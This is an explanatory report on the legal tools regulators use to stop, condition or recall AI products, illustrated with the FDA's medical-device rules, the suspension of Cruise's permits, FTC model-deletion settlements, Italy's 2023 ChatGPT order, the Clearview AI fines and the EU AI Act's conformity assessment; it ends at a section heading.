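# How regulators can stop or condition the release of AI, and what they cannot compel

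## What it means for a regulator to control the release of AI

Governments decide which medicines, cars and toys companies may sell, and many now hold or are debating similar powers over artificial intelligence. A regulator controls the release of an AI product when it can lawfully keep the product from users, set conditions for offering it, or order the company to change or remove it later. A pre-release gate is a legal condition that a company must meet before it may offer a product. A post-release order requires a company to restrict, change or remove a product already on offer. How much either can achieve depends on the stage a model has reached, because a company has less control over a model as more people get hold of it.

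### From training to published weights

An AI model is a large network of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the network produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed this data to the network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and they alternate this with tests until the model performs as they want. The result is often a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

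People rarely use an AI model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is an AI system, a usable product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The difference matters to a regulator because a company can add a filter to a system without retraining the model inside it, whereas a flaw in one popular model turns up in many of the products that other companies have built on it.

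A developer can also use a model inside the company before any customer sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees may run versions that comply with any request, and may let the model read the company's code or start new training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate phase in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It isolates models during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when outsiders get access. In 2026, a legal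 dispute arose over whether a model may count as being on the market before customers can buy it.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of release to outsiders: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. With hosted access, people use the model through a website or app while it stays on the company's servers. An API, or application programming interface, lets customers' own software send requests to the model there. Developers may begin with a few selected customers because, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a company can update or shut down every instance of a hosted model with little disruption while only a small group uses it. OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, studying possible harms as it went. Stability AI began in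 2022 by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release once anyone can download them. This asymmetry is the starting point of *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), joint guidance from the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. After release, the developer can no longer choose who uses the model, monitor what they do with it or roll it back, and a safety fix works only where users choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes the risks as spreading across borders irreversibly. Running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, which limits misuse, but the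 framework still concludes that developers should set more cautious thresholds for publishing weights than for offering a hosted service. A regulator that acts before publication has one company to deal with, but afterwards it may have thousands of holders of copies in many countries.

### Gates, orders and the tools behind them

Suppose a small company pays a large developer for access to a general-purpose model and uses it to build a chatbot that gives medical advice. A chain of clinics then offers the chatbot to its patients. In legal terms, the large developer is the provider of the model because it developed the model and offers it under its own name. The small company is the provider of the system, and the chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. Most duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a product is placed on the market, which means it is first supplied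 in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business.

Regulators have a fairly small set of tools for controlling such a product, and laws combine them in different ways.

| Tool | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Forbids a product or a use outright | Before and after release |
| Licence | Keeps the product off the market until an authority approves it | Before release |
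| Self-assessment | Requires the provider to check its own product against the legal requirements before offering it | Before release |
| Notification | Obliges the company to tell an authority about the product, with or without waiting for a reply | Usually before release |
| Information demand | Compels the company to hand over documents or answer questions | At any stage the law covers |
| Access for testing | Lets officials or outside experts examine the product themselves | At any stage the law covers |
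| Corrective order | Requires a particular change, such as a filter or a warning | After release |
| Withdrawal | Stops further supply | After release |
| Recall | Also takes back or disables what users already have | After release |
| Fine | Makes the company pay for breaking a rule | After a breach |
| Court injunction | Puts a judge's authority behind a command to act or to stop | Before or after release |

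Under self-assessment, a company decides for itself whether its product meets the requirements for release. EU law uses the term conformity assessment for the check that a product meets legal requirements before sale, and for many products the provider carries it out. Some rules also require a written record. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites European guidance under which developers must state in a report why they decided to go ahead with a release. The company still makes the decision, but the regulator gains a document to compare with later events.

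How withdrawal and recall work depends on how the AI was released. If the medical chatbot runs on the company's servers, switching it off does both. If the company has published the weights of its own medical model, it can withdraw the model by taking down the download page, but a recall would need the cooperation of everyone who has kept a copy.

Demands for information work only if an authority knows whom to ask and about what. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let officials request code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper object that officials would already need to know which companies to investigate, and a system used only inside a company produces no user complaints or press reports to alert them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with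 medicines, where companies must submit trial plans and results before and during testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers should disclose the capabilities of their internal models, how staff use them, the safeguards around them and who governs their use.

Access for testing can reveal more than documents, because the examiner can look for problems that the company has missed or left out. Developers sometimes grant this access without being ordered to. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards, under protocols covering the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment and publication. Such an arrangement can produce good evidence, but it gives a public authority no right to the same access at another company, or at OpenAI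 if OpenAI withdraws its consent.

### Four questions to ask of any release law

Laws that look alike on paper can leave a regulator with very different powers. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. What event triggers the law?
2. Who decides?
3. Who must prove safety or danger?
4. What happens if the company refuses to comply?

The trigger determines how early a regulator can intervene. Kwon and Casper trace many current gaps to product law, in which development ends before sale begins and duties begin when the product enters the market. The trigger could come much earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run, the reward-based part of training, on its most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would be a safety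 case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI said AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of those industries. Safety cases are also relevant to the third question, because whoever has to write one carries the burden of proof.

Under a licence regime, the company needs a licence from a health authority before it can offer the medical chatbot to patients. The company has to show that the chatbot is safe enough, perhaps with tests of how reliably it sends people with chest pain to emergency care. Weak evidence counts against the company, and so does delay, because no patient may use the product while the authority reviews the evidence. If the company will not hand over its test results, the authority can simply withhold the licence. If the company launches anyway, it breaks the law by operating without a licence, and nobody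 has to prove that the chatbot's advice was bad.

This protection delays access for patients whom a good chatbot would have helped, and it requires the authority to have staff who can judge the evidence. If the large developer replaces the underlying model a month after approval, the chatbot may give different advice under the same name, so the law also has to specify which changes require a new licence.

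Under a fines-only regime, the company launches when it thinks the chatbot is ready. The authority can act only after the company breaks a rule and someone notices, such as a doctor or the family of a patient whom the chatbot told to stay at home. The authority then decides whether to bring a case, and it must prove the breach. Delay favours the company because the chatbot stays online during the investigation and any appeal. If the company refuses to change the product, the authority can fine it again but cannot switch the chatbot off. A rich company may treat the fines as a running cost, and a poor one may go bankrupt without paying them, which would not help its patients.

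### Control before harm or after it

Lawmakers have faced this choice in many industries, and economists have a standard way of analysing it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, compared safety rules set in advance with liability, the duty to compensate victims afterwards. He argued that liability is favoured when private parties know more about the risk than the authority does, and rules when those who cause harm could not pay for all of it or might escape a lawsuit. The choice also depends on what each method costs to administer.

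A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns part of this into mathematics. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. Society does best if the company chooses *x* to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But victims sue only with probability *q*, and the company cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. Left to liability alone, it will minimise

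*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose an accident with the medical chatbot would do €100 million of harm, the company owns €10 million, and there is an even chance that victims sue. The company will take only as much care as would make sense for a harm of €5 million.

A safety standard avoids this problem because the company must meet it before operating. But the regulator in the model does not know how much harm each company could do, so it sets a single standard suited to the average, which is stricter than necessary for safer companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell shows that the standard still works better than liability if lawsuits are unlikely enough, if assets are small enough, or if the companies pose similar risks. Liability alone is best when every victim would sue and every company could pay in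 full. In between, combining the two works better than using either alone, and the standard can be lower than it would be without liability because the fear of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to exceed it. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) describes such a combination in American medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration oversees trials before sale and patients can sue manufacturers afterwards.

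Shavell uses "liability" to mean private lawsuits, but a regulator's fine acts on a company in much the same way, with *q* as the chance that the authority detects and proves a breach. Applied to AI, some of his considerations favor liability and others weigh against it. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to let them decide and pay for their mistakes. But harm from a widely used model may be hard to trace or spread thinly across many people, and Shavell expects lawsuits to fail under these conditions. The harm from the largest accidents could also exceed what even a big company owns.

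His model does not include a regulator that allows a product's release, monitors it and then stops it. This option matters for AI because good evidence often emerges only once people use a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. A post-release order lets an authority learn from early complaints about a medical chatbot and prevent many later ones, if the complaints reach it and the company can still turn the chatbot off.

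## Older laws stop AI products, 2019 to 2023

Authorities halted AI products well before any country passed a general AI law. They used laws on medical devices, road traffic, unfair trade and personal data, which gave them very uneven powers. One company lost its whole business after a regulator suspended its permits, while another ignored orders from half a dozen countries and kept operating.

### Permission to sell medical software

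The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before release and has allowed hundreds onto the market. US law treats software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and a company usually needs the FDA's agreement before selling a device that carries more than a low risk. For the riskiest devices, the company must show that the product is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials. For most others, it must show through a route called 510(k) that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Low- or moderate-risk devices with no such equivalent go through a route called De Novo.

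In April 2018 the FDA used De Novo to authorize IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first AI device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. By October 2023 the FDA's list of AI devices had nearly 700 entries, most of them from the 510(k) route. That route is quicker, but the evidence can be weak, because the older product a device is compared with may itself have reached the market through comparison with a still older one.

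A company that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the FDA again. This rule suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its developer wants to retrain every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to avoid repeat applications, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

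Suppose the maker of a retinal program wants it to work with a new camera. The plan might commit the company to testing the updated model on a set number of images from that camera, and to releasing it only if the detection rate stays above an agreed figure. If the model passes, the company can ship the update without another application. The plan does not cover a model that fails the test, or a new use such as diagnosing glaucoma. The scheme would suit the clinics' medical chatbot poorly, because its maker may not know when or how the large developer will change the underlying model.

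The FDA's authority also depends on what a company intends its product to do. A firm that sells a chatbot for assessing chest pain needs clearance, but the developer of a general chatbot that people ask about chest pain usually does not. If a company sells a device without the required clearance, the FDA can ask a court to seize the device or forbid its sale. It can also order a recall if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

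### Cruise loses its permits

California's regulation of self-driving cars is the clearest example of the power a permit gives a regulator. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing the cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before letting the companies expand, according to its *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023 the commission nonetheless allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

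On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck and trapped her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. *Cruise shuts down self-driving cars due to California safety concerns* reports that the DMV said Cruise had at first failed to provide the complete video, while Cruise said it had shared the footage quickly. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection and had not told them about the dragging.

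The DMV suspended both driverless permits on 24 October with immediate effect. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department gave four legal grounds:

- The cars were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.
- Its conduct made testing on public roads an unreasonable risk.
- Public safety required an immediate suspension.

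The suspension had no end date. Cruise would get the permits back only when the DMV was satisfied that it had met the department's requirements, and until then it could test in California only with a safety driver. Delay therefore hurt the company, as it does under any licence regime. The second ground let the DMV punish a misleading account of an accident by stopping the whole service.

Cruise had five days to appeal. Instead it halted its robotaxis across the United States, including in states where the DMV has no authority. It then recalled 950 cars to change their software, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. Over the next year it agreed to pay roughly $2.1 million to state and federal authorities, including a criminal fine for a false accident report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more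 than $10 billion. It blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause. But Cruise had lost more than a year to its competitors, which hurt it far more than the fines did.

### Settlements that destroy models

AI companies do not need a permit from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually investigates a company, drafts a complaint and negotiates an order that the company accepts without a trial. If the company later breaks the order, it faces a penalty for each violation. In 2019 the FTC began using such orders to make companies destroy algorithms as well as data. The first was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, but the company was already bankrupt.

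The case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, was a more useful test. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they chose it, but had switched it on by default for most of them. Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and used the result to develop facial recognition for business customers. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, the company had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the facial data it had collected without consent, and any facial recognition models developed with users' photos or videos. It had 90 days to destroy the models and had to confirm their destruction under penalty of perjury.

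The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app had collected information about children's food and weight without proper parental consent, which broke a federal law on children's privacy. The companies paid $1.5 million, deleted the illegally collected data and agreed to destroy any models or algorithms derived from it.

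Model deletion is meant to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had. Deleting only the photos would have left Everalbum with the benefit, because a trained model keeps what it learned from them. Developers cannot simply remove one person's data from a trained network, so the FTC required Everalbum to delete the whole model.

The remedy has weaknesses. It relies on the company to trace which models used which data and to report honestly whether it destroyed every copy. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, had already released a newer model that it said contained no data from Ever users, so the order did not put it out of business. Because Everalbum and WW settled, no court ruled on whether the FTC could have forced deletion on them. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a general-purpose model would have far more reason to contest deletion.

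The FTC went further against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that bought its facial recognition from outside suppliers. From 2012 to 2020, hundreds of its stores used the technology to alert employees when a suspected shoplifter came in. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that these led employees to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent customers. In a December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security or surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms built with them, and to tell its suppliers to do the same. The ban applied only to Rite Aid, so the suppliers could still sell similar systems to other shops.

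### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allowed national privacy authorities to halt an AI product within hours. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an investigation because of press reports about the bug, as it later explained in the *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

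Ten days after the bug, the Garante issued an emergency order with four main findings (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but the company did not check users' ages.

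The order rested on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows an authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Garante told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while the investigation continued. It did not order the company to switch ChatGPT off, but a chatbot cannot answer users without processing their data, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The company had no office in the EU, only a representative. According to Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if it did not report on its compliance within 20 days.

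OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the order. The authority's answer, the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), turned the ban into a list of nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

- publish an explanation of how it used personal data for training;
- show this explanation to people in Italy when they signed up or returned;
- let people object to its use of data about them from other sources;
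- let people correct false output about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal reason for training on their conversations, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- if it chose legitimate interest, let users object to that training too;
- ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age.

The Garante would suspend the ban as soon as OpenAI had done these things. The other two conditions could wait until after the relaunch. OpenAI had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, and submit a plan for proper age checks by the end of May.

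ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, created forms for objecting to the use of data in training, and added a way to have inaccurate information erased, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI offered additional information across Europe and, in some cases, elsewhere.

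The model was unchanged when ChatGPT returned to Italy. The Garante had not required OpenAI to retrain it or to delete what it had learned from personal data, and OpenAI could keep training on such data under a different legal justification. ChatGPT could still make false statements about people. OpenAI said it could not yet correct them reliably and offered erasure instead. The first age check relied on users to tell the truth. The early conditions all concerned notices, forms and legal grounds, which OpenAI could change within weeks at little cost. This probably helps explain why it cooperated.

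### What the ban did to Italian users

Because Italy cut off ChatGPT suddenly while its neighbours kept it, economists could use the ban as a natural experiment. The most widely quoted result is from an early paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days. That figure covers only the chance that users affiliated with an organisation would publish a software release on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Broader measures of these users' output showed no significant change, and the fall in releases disappeared within days. Users without an affiliation showed no significant change on any measure.

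The same economists replaced this paper with a larger one a year later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy:

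effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before).

This removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. The estimate also allows for lasting differences between individual users and for different trends in Italy and elsewhere.

Across all users, the ban had no significant effect on output. About 23% of users did some productive work on the site on a typical day, and the estimated change was an increase of 0.6 percentage points (standard error 0.8). Italian users did close fewer issues, which are bug reports and other tasks on a project's list. Their daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points, from a typical 1.4% or so. Without ChatGPT, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to record productive activity in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir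 and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on faulty answers they could not recognise, though they cannot rule out that ChatGPT was a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, over a much longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. When developers lost ChatGPT, their productivity fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Having the tool raised beginners' productivity the most.

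The longer window suits software projects better because they take more than four days, but it also gives other differences between the countries more time to distort the result. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available, so both studies measure the loss of one chatbot rather than of AI help in general. Together, they suggest that this loss harmed programmers moderately at most, but they don't settle how it affected beginners.

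Investors reacted more strongly. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a study by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, in which shares of the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI lagged behind those of matched European firms by about 9% during the ban. That gap seems too large to reflect only the loss of one chatbot for a month, so investors may also have been pricing in the chance that Italy would restrict AI again.

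Many Italians tried to get round the block. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a user appear to be in another country, and the Tor network hides where a connection comes from. Kreitmeir and Raschky used patterns in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have used these tools without the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a relative scale of 0 to 100, and over the week they averaged 21 points above the estimate. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. The researchers had no data on VPN use itself, so they could not tell how many people got through. An order of this kind binds the company, but determined users can still reach a service that stays online abroad.

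### The fine that did not survive

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the fine as the first under the GDPR over generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not properly informed users, and had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the authority. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign that was one of the nine conditions, and ordered a new one lasting six months.

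OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court found the Garante no longer had authority to decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in one European country answers to that country's authority for its cross-border activities. OpenAI had no such establishment when the Garante issued its emergency order, so any national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its European base. The Garante did not reach its final decision until nine months later, and the court held that a case still open in February had to move to Ireland. Other European authorities had already sent their files to Dublin.

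The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments and did not decide whether the company had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the Garante's findings were difficult to contest. The emergency order had produced changes in four weeks, but the formal case took nearly three more years and ended with OpenAI paying no fine and running no campaign. Italy would now find it harder to repeat the emergency order against OpenAI, because an authority that is not leading a case can act alone only in exceptional circumstances and for up to three months. It can act more freely against companies with no European base, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it acted against in 2025.

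### Clearview AI and the limits of an order

Clearview AI, a New York company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that police can use to identify people. European authorities considered this illegal. Italy fined the company €20 million in February 2022, and Greece and France each fined it the same amount later that year. Britain fined it £7.5 million and the Netherlands €30.5 million. Most of these authorities also told Clearview to stop collecting images of their residents and to delete those it had.

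Clearview did not comply, arguing that European law did not apply to it because it had no offices or customers in the EU. France had threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, and in 2023 it demanded €5.2 million in such penalties. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, it said Clearview had continued the violations after its investigation and that it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. The fines total roughly €100 million, but no authority has reported collecting any of it. In Britain, a tribunal overturned Clearview's fine in 2023 on grounds of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025 and sent the case back.

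Unlike Clearview, OpenAI obeyed Italy within days, because it had more to lose. It also had no EU office in March 2023, but it had many Italian users and wanted to keep serving the rest of Europe, where other authorities could have followed Italy's example. Clearview had already given up on European customers, and its photographs and servers were out of the authorities' reach. Sweden had more success against the Swedish police, which it could reach. Its privacy authority fined them about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview's product.

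In the United States, the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting facial data. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed never again to sell access to its database to most private businesses nationwide, and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. US courts could enforce that promise because Clearview needed to keep operating in the country. Clearview could not afford a large payment when it settled a separate class action, so it gave the people whose faces it had collected a claim to a 23% stake in the company. Their compensation now depends on the company's success.

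## The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems, proposed in 2021 and amended in 2026

The authorities that stopped Cruise and ChatGPT relied on laws about road traffic and personal data. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on AI itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, informally agreed on it in December 2023, according to europeansources.info. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. In July 2026 an amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the largest group of duties days before many of them were due to begin. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the combined text.

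For AI systems, the Act works much like the EU's laws on toys and lifts. The manufacturer makes sure its product meets the legal requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. National inspectors then check products on sale and remove the ones that fail. Article 74 of the Act applies the EU's general regulation on product inspections to AI systems. The Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU.

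The Act's requirements depend mainly on a system's purpose. The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. It requires some other systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. General-purpose models have separate rules, which the Commission enforces.

### What Article 5 forbids

Most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover AI systems that:

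- manipulate people covertly or deceptively, or exploit their age, disability or social situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- score people on their behaviour or personality, leading to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages;
- predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
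- infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- use biometric data, such as facial images, to deduce someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
- identify people in public places in real time for the police, with three exceptions.

A ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes and child abuse material joined the list on 2 December 2026.

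The AI Act explicitly bans scraping facial images, which closely matches what Clearview AI did. Privacy authorities had to rely on general data protection principles against that practice. The explicit ban does not make a fine against such a company any easier to collect.

Several of the bans are narrower than they appear. To prove unlawful manipulation, an authority must show that the system seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and that it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and education, so it protects a shop's cashier but not its customers. Elsewhere, emotion recognition counts as high-risk and people must be told about it, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

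The rule on live facial recognition does not forbid companies to sell it, but it forbids the police to use it except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Their country must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete everything they collected.

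### A CV-screening tool on its way to market

Suppose a company builds a tool that scores job applications, and employers interview only the highest scorers. If the company launches the tool after 2 December 2027, it will have to go through the full procedure for high-risk systems.

The company first classifies its product. According to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include recruitment, biometrics, critical infrastructure, employee evaluation and access to education. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but the scoring tool would not, because it profiles people (automatically evaluates their personal characteristics), and a listed system that does this is always high-risk.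 The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but if it claims one, it has to write down its reasons and still enter the system in an EU database.

Next, the company has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. It must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and test the tool before release. Its training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. A tool trained on the past decisions of a bank that mostly hired men could favour male applicants, so the company has to look for such bias and correct it. If it cannot do this any other way, the Omnibus lets it process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, under strict safeguards. The company also has to keep technical documentation, give employers clear instructions, and design the tool so that it logs its operation and a person can oversee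 it.

The Act does not specify how accurate or fair the tool has to be. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the company chooses both. For example, it might allow the average scores of equally qualified men and women to differ by up to two points. The company also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Technical standards could narrow this freedom. If the company follows a harmonised standard, a European standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers.

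Then comes the conformity assessment. For a recruitment tool, Annex VI gives the company three tasks:

1. Verify that its quality management system, the set of internal procedures for building and checking the product, meets the Act's requirements.
2. Examine the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. Verify that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after release match the documentation.

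The company's own staff can do all of this. They do not send the file to an authority, and nobody outside the company has to approve it.

If the tool passes, the company signs a declaration that the tool complies with the Act. The declaration must state that the company issues it under its "sole responsibility", and the company must keep it for ten years. The company then adds a digital CE mark and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry describes the tool's purpose and lists the countries where it is offered. The company can start selling the tool that day without waiting for a reply.

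A system must pass this assessment before release, but the provider conducts it, so a careless provider could choose easy tests and pass its own product. The Commission can tighten the procedure without a new law, because Article 43 lets it extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other self-assessed uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

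A later change to the tool requires a new assessment if the first assessment did not plan for it and the change affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the company can describe expected changes in advance and make them without a new assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan for medical devices, except that the FDA reviews that plan, while only the company reviews this one.

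### When an outside body must agree

Some systems need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Among the uses in Annex III, this applies only to biometrics, such as facial recognition. Providers can assess their own biometric systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where those are missing, specifications issued by the Commission. If neither exists, they must use a notified body.

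The other group is products that already need an outside check under older EU laws, such as many medical devices. If AI is the product or one of its safety components, the assessor adds the AI Act's requirements to the existing check. The medical chatbot that the clinics offer patients would probably belong here, because EU law treats most software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a device that needs outside assessment.

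A notified body can examine the training and test data, demand further tests and run its own. If everything else is not enough, it can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. It must refuse a certificate to a system that does not comply. If the training data are at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Certificates last up to four years for uses in Annex III and up to five for other products. The body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

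This is close to a licence, although the provider can choose among notified bodies and may prefer a lenient one. The provider has no choice when it sells biometric systems to the police or to immigration or asylum authorities, because the market surveillance authority then acts as the notified body. In those cases, a public authority decides before release. An authority can also allow a high-risk system onto its national market before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting public security or people's lives.

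### What an authority can do after release

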